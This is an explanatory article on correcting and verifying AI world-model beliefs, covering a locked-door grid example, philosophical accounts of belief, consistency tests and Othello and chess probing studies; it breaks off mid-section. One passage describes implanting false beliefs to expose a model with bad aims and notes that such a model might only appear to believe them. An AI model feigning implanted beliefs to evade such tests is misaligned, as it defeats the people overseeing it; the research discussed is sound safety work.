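# Correcting and Verifying What an AI Model Believes About the World

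## What is a world-model belief, and what would correcting one involve?

A world-model belief is something an AI system treats as true of its surroundings, such as that a door is open or that a certain key fits it. Some are wrong from the start, and others go out of date. A chatbot may name a chief executive who left last year, and a robot may steer for a gap that someone has since blocked. Researchers try to correct such errors and then check whether the correction worked. Checking is often harder than correcting, because a model can give the right answer to a question and otherwise behave as it did before.

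Much of this research uses the word "belief" loosely, to mean that a system behaves fairly consistently as though a claim were true. Philosophers set stricter criteria. According to the Alignment Forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, language models have something closer to a collection of belief-like tendencies in behaviour than crisp beliefs that anyone can easily check.

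### Models, weights and agents

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given some words, it computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, to improve its performance.

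A model's weights hold what it has kept from training, and they stay fixed once training ends. Its activations, the numbers the network computes internally while it processes an input, are different for every input and hold the results of processing that text. A correction can therefore be made through the activations or the weights. Adding the line "the door is locked" to the prompt, the text that a user or another program supplies, changes the activations, and the effect lasts only as long as the line stays in the prompt. Finetuning, which means further training on extra data, changes the weights and so affects every later conversation.

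An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or the controls of a game, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the policy as $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)$, the probability of taking action $a_t$ given the task $g$ and the history $h_t$ of everything the agent has observed and done so far. A language model agent's policy is implicit in its weights, and researchers mostly have to infer it from what the agent does.

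### Two meanings of "world model"

*A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (World Labs, 2026) calls "world model" one of the most overloaded terms in AI and traces the phrase to Kenneth Craik, a psychologist who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. In the press, the term now often refers to systems that generate or simulate physical scenes, such as Genie 4, which DeepMind released in October 2026. *世界模型* (Science and Technology Daily, 科技日报, 2026) lists Genie 4 among the year's landmarks.

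For research on beliefs, two older meanings matter more. In one, a world model represents how things currently stand. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room with everything in it, and the world model is the robot's position on a simplified floor plan, which is enough to determine how the robot should move. They deliberately do not require the network to predict the results of an action.

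Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, make the opposite choice. Their subject is planning, for which an agent needs to know what its actions will do. They start from the transition function $P_{ss'}(a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A world model, for them, is any approximation $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ that stays within a fixed error of the truth:

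$$|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)| \le \epsilon$$

This is a transition model, and a system could have either kind without the other. A chess rulebook explains how the pieces move but not where they are in a particular game, which a photograph of the board would show. Choosing a move requires both. To cover the whole subject, a world model can be defined broadly as whatever in a system represents the state of its surroundings or predicts how they change.

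Surveys of the field draw a similar distinction. *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides the literature into work that treats world models as a way to understand the world and work that treats them as a way to predict the future. The match is imperfect because "understanding" here includes grasping mechanisms as well as knowing the present state. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) notes that a model may infer a compact state that is good enough for decisions and still render poor images, while a video generator may produce realistic futures but lose track of hidden facts that an agent's next move depends on.

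### An agent at a locked door

Much of the research uses very small worlds, because the experimenter knows exactly what is true in them. In Farama's *Door Key*, a widely used test environment, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. The agent sees only a seven-by-seven patch of a grid that can be sixteen by sixteen, so the door may well be out of view when the agent has to decide where to go.

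*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a text version that shows a language model the whole grid at every step. The agent can move left, right, up or down. It picks up the key by walking onto it, and stays where it is if it tries to move into a wall or a locked door. The full state is $s_t = (x_t, y_t, h_t, d_t)$, where $x_t$ and $y_t$ give the agent's position, $h_t$ is 1 if it holds the key, and $d_t$ is 1 if the door is open. The grid has 39 walkable cells and 142 valid states, few enough for a planning program to compute the best moves from each one.

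Now suppose that the agent has no key and believes the locked door between it and the goal is open, perhaps because it misread the grid or is relying on something it saw earlier. It has a false state belief, a mistake about what is the case now. Its structural beliefs, which concern how this world works, could all still be correct. These include the beliefs that the key unlocks the door and that a locked door stops anyone who walks into it. Zhu separates the two mathematically by giving the environment its own symbol, $e$, which stays fixed during an episode while the state $s_t$ changes from step to step. An agent can be unsure about either $e$ or $s_t$.

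An error about the current state and an error about the rules can produce the same wrong prediction. If an agent predicts that one step to the right will carry it through a locked door, it may believe that the door is open, or it may believe that locked doors do not block movement. One way to find out which is to tell the agent that the door is locked and ask what happens when it walks into it. If it predicts that it will stay put, it has the rule right and was wrong only about the state of the door.

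A mistake about the rules can also keep a mistake about the state alive. The standard way to revise a state belief, which Zhu sets out, has two steps. The agent uses its transition model to work out what its last action should have led to, and then reweights each possible state by how well that state accounts for the new observation. Say the agent gives a probability of 0.9 to the door being open, steps towards it and finds that it has not moved. If it holds that an open door always lets it through, the probability that the door is open falls to zero. But suppose it holds, wrongly for this grid, that one step in ten fails for no reason. Failing to move then has a probability of 0.1 if the door is open and 1 if it is locked, and the revised probability that the door is open is

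$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 1} \approx 0.47$$

The agent has walked into a locked door and still thinks it almost as likely as not that the door is open.

Roughly speaking, the grid agent holds state beliefs in its activations and structural beliefs in its weights, but this division doesn't hold for language models in general. A language model usually learns which album is a singer's latest during training, so that state belief is in its weights and goes out of date when the next album comes out. A structural belief can come from a prompt, for example as a rule that in this game a key opens only doors of its own colour.

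### Where a belief shows

There are four places to look for the agent's belief about the door, and they need not agree.

The simplest way to find out what a model believes is to ask it, for example, whether the door is open. Okcu and colleagues ask such questions in separate runs, so the answer comes from a different computation than the one that chose the move. The answer can also change with the wording of the question or under pressure from an insistent user.

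A model's belief can also mean what its activations encode. Researchers study this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from the activations. Okcu and colleagues train separate probes for the agent's position, the key and the door. Arghal and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, use a probe to find the likeliest content of each cell in a grid, and treat the resulting "cognitive map" as the model's decoded belief about the grid. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

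The model also makes predictions. A record of an agent's life in the grid is a string of text with alternating observations and actions, and a language model can continue that string from any point. Zhu points out that next-token prediction makes the model a policy when the next item is an action, and a transition model when the next item is the observation that follows an action. The same weights are used for both, but nothing in the computation forces the two to be consistent. Zhu also cautions that a model that can produce plausible sequences may not accurately predict what unfamiliar actions would do.

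Last comes what the agent does, which in the grid means whether it goes for the key or walks straight at the door.

An agent's answers, predictions and actions can disagree in many ways. The agent might answer that the door is locked and then walk into it, or correctly predict that a step to the right will get it nowhere and still take the step. It is easier to miss a case where the agent has a false belief but acts correctly out of habit. If training has taught it always to fetch the key first, it will fetch the key here too, even if a probe and a direct question both indicate that it believes the door is open. The false belief will only show in a grid where fetching the key is a waste of time.

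### What a correction has to do

Correcting the agent means getting it to treat the door as locked. If that succeeds, the target belief changes, along with the beliefs that follow from it. Unrelated beliefs stay the same, and the agent acts differently wherever the target belief is relevant to its decisions.

Even changing the target belief takes more than changing one answer. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) says that in practice, editing a language model usually means replacing an undesired output with a desired one for a single prompt. A model that now completes "the door is" with "locked" might still answer "yes" when asked whether it can walk through. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "belief depth" for what separates a claim that a model genuinely believes from one that it merely repeats.

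Researchers often call the consequences ripple effects, and some are harder to work out than they look. If the door is locked, a step to the right clearly achieves nothing, the agent needs the key, and the shortest way to the goal is longer than it seemed. The key's location is less clear. If nobody has ever opened the door, the key is probably still in its cell. If the agent opened the door earlier and someone has locked it again without the agent knowing, the agent is already carrying the key. "The door is locked" fits both states, so which one the agent should settle on depends on its other beliefs.

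Hase and colleagues show that ordinary facts raise the same difficulty. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, where would he or she live? Several answers are about equally plausible. Philosophers have studied this problem, called belief revision, for decades. In the classical theory, an agent that meets a contradiction gives up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value, but there is no agreement on how to identify them. Later, Bayesian theories replace plain belief with degrees of belief. Hase and colleagues take the Bayesian account as their gold standard, but point out that the right revision under it depends on the agent's prior beliefs. Nobody has a full list of a language model's prior beliefs, so the right answer is harder to specify than in a grid with 142 states, where it can be written down.

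How far a correction should spread depends on the kind of belief. Correcting the agent's belief about this door should not change its beliefs about the walls or the goal, or make it think that doors in other grids are locked. A correction to a structural belief, such as the belief that keys work only on doors of their own colour, should apply to every grid with a coloured door, and it fails if it applies only to the grid where the agent learned it.

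The agent's behaviour should also change: it should now go and get the key. This is a fair test only because the best move depends on which of the two beliefs the agent holds. If the goal were on the agent's side of the door, the best move would be the same under either belief, so unchanged behaviour would not show whether the correction had worked. The tester also needs to know what the agent is trying to achieve, because an agent that gains nothing by reaching the goal has no reason to fetch the key, however well it understands the door.

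### Why anyone wants to do this

The most practical reason to edit a model's beliefs is to repair the model. Hase and colleagues list three uses for editing, which are keeping a model up to date as the world changes, fixing individual factual mistakes, and removing sensitive information. They say the usual training stages do not seem to solve these problems efficiently. Some researchers implant false claims on purpose, either to overwrite hazardous knowledge or to create a situation in which a model with bad aims would reveal itself. These researchers have an even greater need for the same tests of success, since a model that only appears to believe the false claim could defeat the purpose.

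Knowing what an agent believes is useful even if one doesn't want to change those beliefs. According to Richens and colleagues, the benefits of direct access to an agent's world model include being able to apply formal planning methods to it and to predict the agent's behaviour where safety is at stake.

It also helps in working out why an agent failed. Okcu and colleagues distinguish three causes of a bad move. The agent may have represented the state wrongly, preferred the wrong outcome, or had the right information and preferences but acted on neither. Any of these could lead an agent to walk into a locked door, and its moves alone would not show which one did. Correcting its belief about the door would help only in the first case.

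## What must be shown before a belief can be attributed to a model?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers generally use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be the case. People can hold a belief, such as that they have a head, without thinking about it. This definition doesn't specify what to measure, and philosophers disagree about what makes it true that someone takes something to be the case. Some look to behaviour and others to internal processes. For language models, the choice between these views determines which experiments count as evidence.

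### Belief as whatever predicts behaviour

The best-known behavioural account comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways to predict what a system will do. The first uses physics, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The second relies on the system's design, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at the set time. The third, which Dennett calls the intentional stance, treats the system as a rational agent. The observer works out which beliefs and desires the system ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on them. For example, an observer might expect a chess computer to leave a knight alone because it would lose a rook by taking it. For Dennett, a system believes something if that belief is part of the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour.

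This standard may look too easy to satisfy. We could say that a lectern stays put because it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to remain there. Dennett replies that this interpretation gives us no new predictive power, because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs to fit.

A thermostat is a harder case because treating it as an agent helps some people predict it. Dennett allows it a handful of beliefs but points out that little ties them to heat, since the same mechanism, attached differently, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. As a device gains more ways to detect temperature and respond to cold, it becomes harder to use for anything else, and its states are more definitely about temperature. By this standard, a language model that repeats a claim in response to one prompt is close to the thermostat.

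Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, applied the predictive standard in an experiment. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three domains and asked 16 questions about every case. The cases were patients who might have kidney disease, moments in Werewolf (a party game in which players try to identify the secret werewolf among them), and pairs of conditions in social science experiments. Some questions were about probabilities, and others were about decisions, such as whether to test the patient.

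Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, they wrote the probability of a yes as

$$\text{logit} \Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \, \text{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

where $\text{logit}(z)$ is $\ln\frac{z}{1-z}$. Only $z$ varies from patient to patient, while $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ belong to the question. Because $\beta_j$ is positive, a stronger belief that the patient is ill always makes a decision to test more likely. The researchers inferred $z$ from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others.

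For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of held-out answers correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. With the strongest models, the method also worked for domains and ways of posing the decision that were not used in the fitting, so nobody had tailored those beliefs to fit. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions.

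All the questions concerned a single yes-or-no unknown, and none required a series of actions. Smolin and Wilder also accept that a sceptic could grant every prediction and still deny that the models believe anything. The philosopher David Chalmers avoids this dispute in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* by saying that the systems people converse with have "quasi-beliefs". *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes Chalmers explaining that he defines quasi-belief the way accounts like Dennett's define belief. He stipulates this definition and does not claim that it captures what belief really is.

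### Belief as a representation that the model uses

According to representationalism, the rival view, a person believes something when an internal state with the right content plays the right causal role in their thinking. This definition closely paraphrases one by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, which Downes (2025) quotes. Schwitzgebel rejects the view because he thinks it assumes too much about how minds are built.

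Whichever theory of belief is right, researchers have a practical reason to look inside language models. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that economists find out what people believe by offering them bets or paying them for accurate forecasts. Nobody can pay a language model, and it is unclear whether it would care about money. But researchers can read all its weights and activations, alter them, and run the model again from the same starting point.

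*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) sets out a research programme for identifying a system's propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or supposing, each of which is directed at a proposition. This takes more than finding which concepts are active in a network, because if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers must also identify the attitude towards the proposition, because believing that a war has broken out is very different from having a war as a goal. Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log" that lists a system's attitudes as they change. In his chess example, the log records the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself.

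No current method produces such a log. Chalmers finds two ideas in most philosophical theories of what internal states represent. The first is information, meaning that in the relevant conditions the state varies with the thing it represents. The second is use, meaning that the state drives further processing and behaviour suited to that thing. Theories increasingly require both, but a successful probe shows only the first. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models satisfy key conditions from several theories of representation. They treat dispositions to act as a separate question.

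Chalmers proposes "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat could have, so that researchers can study a system's goals and its model of the world without first settling whether it has mental states.

### Four criteria

Herrmann and Levinstein make the representational view more precise with four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

The first requirement is accuracy. What researchers decode from the model should be mostly true on subjects where the model ought to know the answers, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain why it performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein would first use settled facts to establish that a method reads beliefs at all, and only then use it to find the false ones.

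Coherence means that the decoded beliefs should be logically consistent and stay the same when a statement is reworded. A decoding method that works on "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also work on the two joined by "and". Uniformity requires the same method to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. The last requirement, use, is that the model uses the representation to produce its output, as one would use a belief.

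One case they discuss passes the first test but fails the second. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether a sentence was true, and the probes were highly accurate on their test sentences. Those included "Paris is the capital of France" but nothing like "Paris is not the capital of France". Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the probes on negated sentences. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, about what guessing gives on an evenly split set, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. A sentence and its negation can't both be true, so the probes were reading something other than truth. The model may still have represented truth in some way that the probes missed.

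Coherence isn't enough by itself either. A tester can check it without knowing any answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent set of beliefs gives the two options probabilities that add up to one. However, other properties can behave much as truth does. One of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples is "most Westerners believe this", which also coincides with truth on the well-settled facts that testers have to rely on.

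To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers alter it and see whether the model's behavior changes. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers push its internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it then recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that the representation guided its advice. Most cases are less clear, because a model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive both benefit from true beliefs but will act on them very differently.

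### Measuring consistency

Parts of the coherence requirement can be tested from a model's answers alone. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase et al., 2021) did this with models of about 100 million weights, which is small by today's standards. The models had been finetuned to answer questions or to label claims true or false.

| What the test checks | Example | Consistent answers |
|---|---|---|
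| Same answer to a reworded question | "Player Ali Kanaan plays for what team?" and "What team is Ali Kanaan associated with?" | 69.5% |
| Same answer when a database-style prompt uses a synonym | "award received" and "winner of" | 25.8% |
| Accepting what follows from a claim the model accepts | A viper is a vertebrate, so a viper has a brain | 85.6% |
| Rejecting a claim when the model rejects what follows from it | If a viper has no brain, it is not a vertebrate | 16.5% |

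The last two rows test the same logical link in opposite directions, with different results. A model could score well on the third row just by getting most claims right individually. The fourth row covers only cases where the model rejected the consequence. If the two beliefs were connected, it would have rejected the original claim too, but it rarely did.

The model also gave matching answers to the reworded questions more often when its original answer was correct (92%) than when it was wrong (61%). So in a good share of its errors, the model had no settled answer rather than a false belief in any strong sense, and a "correction" would have had nothing definite to replace. When Hase and colleagues trained the right answers into the model, agreement on the questions it had got wrong rose from 61% to 95%. They conclude that an update can create a fairly consistent belief where there was none.

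Reversing a model's verdict on one claim can also change its verdicts on others. The researchers drew "belief graphs" by reversing a model's verdict on each of 10,444 factual claims and recording which other verdicts changed. Every claim was connected to at least one other, and the connections they inspected looked essentially random. For one claim in twenty, reversing the verdict turned at least 211 correct verdicts into mistakes. The published version, *Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models* (Hase, Diab and colleagues, 2023), dropped the question from the title and reported "only limited consistency between factual beliefs".

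### Is there a stable belief to find?

Results like these support the more basic objection that a model has no belief about a matter if its answer changes with the wording. Chalmers replies that people also give many wrong answers and still count as having beliefs. If a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, he thinks this suggests a false belief. If the answer depends on the prompt, he accepts that the model has no stable belief and compares its state to what Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing" in people. Dennett had already allowed that when people contradict or deceive themselves, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe.

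The objection has weakened somewhat since 2021. For the best models that Smolin and Wilder tested, one request for a probability captured over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. In weak models, the stated probability was much less predictive.

Even in capable models, a belief may belong to one conversation and not to the model as a whole. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case five separate times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between these pieces of reasoning. Two copies of a model with the same weights and evidence can therefore end up with different beliefs about the same patient. Chalmers also ties quasi-beliefs to the conversation thread, for more philosophical reasons.

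### Why choices alone don't settle it

Suppose now that an agent has perfectly stable beliefs and acts on them sensibly. Its choices can still fail to reveal what they are.

Suppose two agents face the door again, and neither can see whether it is locked. The route through the door pays 10 if the door is open and 0 if it is locked. A detour pays a sure amount $d$, which the tester can vary. The first agent gives the door a 0.5 chance of being open and values the payment at its full 10, so the door route is worth $0.5 \times 10 = 5$ to it. The second agent is certain that the door is open but values getting through it at only 5, so the route is worth $1 \times 5 = 5$ to it. Both take the door when the detour pays less than 5 and the detour when it pays more, so the tester can't tell them apart by varying $d$.

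More generally, if an agent assigns probability $p$ to the door being open and value $v$ to getting through, its switching point shows only the product $pv$. A probability of 0.8 with a value of 6.25 would fit these choices just as well.

The difference matters when someone tries to correct the belief. Suppose a tester opens the door and convinces both agents that it is open. The first agent's switching point rises to 10, while the second agent's stays at 5. Judging by behaviour, the tester would conclude that the correction had failed on the second agent, even though that agent had the right belief all along.

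### Ramsey's and Savage's solution

The philosopher Frank Ramsey, in 1926, and the statistician Leonard Savage, in the 1950s, showed how to separate belief from value using only choices between bets that offer the same prize on different events. Herrmann and Levinstein give the simplest version, a choice between a dollar if one claim is true and a dollar if another is.

In the grid, the tester could let the agent choose between winning a token if the door is open and winning the same token if a fair coin lands heads. If the token is worth $w$ to the agent, the first bet is worth $pw$ and the second $0.5w$. The $w$ cancels out, so the choice depends only on $p$. The first agent will be indifferent between the bets, and the second agent will choose the bet on the door. The tester can find $p$ for any agent by replacing the coin with other known chances. The switching point of 5 then gives the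 value of the route, $v = 5/p$.

This takes for granted that the agent gives the coin a probability of one half. Ramsey found a way to get that from choices as well. He looked for a proposition whose truth the agent doesn't care about for its own sake, and two prizes, one better than the other. Suppose the agent is indifferent between getting the better prize if the proposition is true (and the worse one if it is false) and the reverse. If it gives the proposition probability $q$ and values the prizes at $a$ and $b$, then

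$$qa + (1-q)b = qb + (1-q)a$$

and since $a$ and $b$ differ, $q$ must be one half. From that fixed point Ramsey built a scale for value and then measured other degrees of belief. If an agent is indifferent between something worth $m$ for certain and a gamble that gives $a$ if a claim is true and $b$ if it is false, its degree of belief in the claim is $(m-b)/(a-b)$.

Savage proved more generally that if an agent's preferences among all possible acts satisfy a set of axioms, it chooses as though it were maximizing expected value. Its preferences then determine a single set of probabilities and a scale of value, except for the scale's zero point and unit.

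The axioms are demanding. The agent must be able to rank any two acts, including bizarre ones it will never face, and its rankings must never run in a circle. When two acts lead to the same result in some situation, that result must not affect the choice between them. A prize must also be worth the same whatever the true state is. Suppose the token is worth twice as much to the agent when the door is open, perhaps because the agent can spend it only on the other side. An agent that thinks the door is equally likely to be open or locked will then value a bet on "open" twice as much as a bet on "locked". An agent that gives the door a two-thirds chance of being open and values the token equally in both cases will do the same, so the bets still don't show whether the preference comes from the agent's beliefs or its values.

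Smolin and Wilder ran into the same difficulty with language models. They described equivalent decisions as a probability threshold, as costs for each kind of mistake, and as a bet. A bet that wins $r$ points or loses one is worth taking when the chance of winning is above $1/(r+1)$, so for $r = 2$ the threshold is one third. The strongest models came close to the right thresholds with all three descriptions. Weaker models often used a higher threshold when the decision was described as a bet. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain this, in which case the difference would come from the models' preferences rather than their beliefs.

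To separate belief from preference, they tie the scale of $z$ to the probabilities that the models report. Otherwise, one could rescale $z$, adjust each $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ to compensate, and predict the decisions equally well. The separation therefore depends partly on assuming that the reported probabilities reflect what the models believe.

### Agents that may be irrational

Ramsey and Savage both assume that the agent chooses what is best given its own beliefs and preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without that assumption. They study people, who depart from rationality in systematic ways, and they list false beliefs among the causes.

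They split an agent into two parts. A reward function $R$ measures how good each action is in each state, and a planner $f$ turns the reward function into a policy $\pi$, so that $f(R) = \pi$. The planner includes everything that determines how the agent acts on what it wants, including mistakes such as a false belief about a door. They then assume, in the observer's favor, that it knows the environment and the agent's policy perfectly.

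Observing everything an agent does is not enough to determine what it believes or wants. For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output $\pi$. An agent that walks into a locked door might want to reach the goal and think the door is open. It might know that the door is locked and enjoy bumping into it. Or it might hate touching doors and reliably choose the worst action available. All three explanations fit what the agent does, in this situation and in all others.

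Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together, and find that this favours the wrong explanations. One absurd explanation is that the agent plans perfectly and gets a reward of 1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else. Its description is hardly longer than that of the agent's policy, and no explanation that generates the policy can be much shorter. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward also yields the same behaviour from a description of about the same length, so choosing the simplest explanation can't distinguish what an agent wants from the exact opposite.

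A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. This is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. Because the measure of simplicity depends on the programming language, they restrict the result to languages that are reasonable in a sense they define.

They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that no amount of observation can supply them. People agree about one another's motives because they share such assumptions. Dennett's rule of attributing the beliefs and desires that a system ought to have is an assumption of this kind. Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy requirement is also, in part, such an assumption. They link it to the "principle of charity" in philosophy, which says that an interpreter should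 start by taking a speaker's beliefs to be mostly true. These assumptions are safer to make about people than about language models, which, as Herrmann and Levinstein note, share neither our evolutionary history nor our culture.

The impossibility result applies to observers who can see only behaviour. Activations provide further evidence, though a researcher still needs some reason to count one internal state as a belief and another as a goal. Experimenters can also remove one of the unknowns by giving the agent a goal and checking that it pursues that goal competently. Richens and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, a world model can be recovered from the agent's choices.

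## Can beliefs about the world be read from a model's activations?

In board games, researchers can read almost the whole state of play from a network's activations, and they have sometimes shown that the network uses it to choose its moves. They have found it much harder to read from a language model's activations whether it takes an arbitrary sentence to be true. Both kinds of work rely on probes, and most disputes are about what a successful probe shows.

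### How to train and test a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network that has learned a board game represents what is on a certain square. She runs the network on thousands of games. After each move, she records the activations at one layer, perhaps 512 numbers, and labels them with the square's true contents, which a simple program can work out from the rules. She then trains a classifier to predict the label from these numbers, without changing the network. Finally, she tests the classifier on games it wasn't trained on, and repeats the procedure for the other layers.

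In a linear probe, each possible answer gets a score that is a weighted sum of the activations. If $x$ stands for the activations and $W$ for a table with one row of weights per answer, the probe's output is

$$p(x) = \text{softmax}(Wx)$$

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts $W$ to raise the probability of the correct labels. Each row of $W$ is a direction in the space of possible activations, and a score measures how far the activations point that way.

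A nonlinear probe adds a layer of simple units in between:

$$p(x) = \text{softmax}(W_1 \, \text{ReLU}(W_2 x))$$

$W_2$ computes a set of weighted sums, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and $W_1$ combines the results. This probe can detect patterns such as "one or the other but not both", which no single weighted sum can detect.

The probe's extra power makes its accuracy harder to interpret. Activations usually preserve much of the input, so a strong enough probe could work out the board from the moves, as a chess player can from a written record. It would then be accurate even if the network had never computed the board.

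Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe is just memorizing its labels. Their probes used the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to assign words one of 45 part-of-speech labels, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared, so a probe could only learn the labels by memorizing them. They defined "selectivity" as accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus accuracy on the control task.

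| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score about the same on the real task. The control task shows that the large nonlinear probe could have learned almost any labelling, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Low selectivity doesn't prove that the information is missing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says that low selectivity leaves researchers unable to tell what the probe exploited.

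*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels is due to the probe alone. Activations that make it easy to identify each word also make random labels easier to memorize. Many researchers therefore add a second baseline, the same probe trained on a network with random weights. Others design a control to test for a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when copied into another run. Early states worked more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes beat probes trained on the shuffled labels.

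### The Othello network

The best-known evidence that a network can build a world model from text alone comes from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. A new disc flips any line of opposing discs trapped between it and another of the player's discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small eight-layer network of the same type as a language model on 20 million random legal games. Each game was given only as a list of squares such as "E3", without the board or the rules.

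After training, the network's top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether it had memorized games, the researchers trained another copy without games that began with one of the four opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the network to a crow outside a window that hears the players' moves, never sees the board, and one day starts calling out legal moves. The obvious explanation is that the crow is keeping track of the board.

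Li and colleagues looked for that board with probes. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27% or so they got wrong on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer. They still got about 26% wrong on the random network, so they weren't simply computing the board themselves.

To find out whether the network used the board, the researchers changed it. They chose a disc, such as a white one on E6, and nudged the activations until the probe reported a black one:

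$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $B'$ is the board with the changed disc, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's output is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each nudge. They repeated the edit over several layers, because later layers would otherwise restore the original disc from unedited information. They then compared the $N$ legal moves on the new board with the network's top $N$ choices and counted the wrong inclusions and omissions. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 for boards that no legal game could produce. Those boards can't have appeared in training, so memorized games don't explain why the network's moves fitted them.

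The linear probes had failed because of the labels they were trained to predict. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. The discs of the player about to move are black on Black's turn and white on White's, so a colour probe would have to switch the colour it assigns to those discs after every move, which a single weighted sum can't do.

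With the right labels, editing became simple too. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for a square to the activations, and average errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with only 0.02 errors. The network may also use a shortcut alongside the board. From about the middle of the game, it often had the right list of legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, though editing the board still changed its moves in these late positions.

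### Chess, and a person's skill

Random games are artificial training data, and Nanda's method had worked poorly on an Othello network trained on human games. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that the human dataset was too small. He trained networks to predict the next character in the records of 16 million human chess games. A linear probe then classified each square as one of 13 possibilities. It was right 99.6% of the time on the larger network, compared with 74.7% when that network's weights were random.

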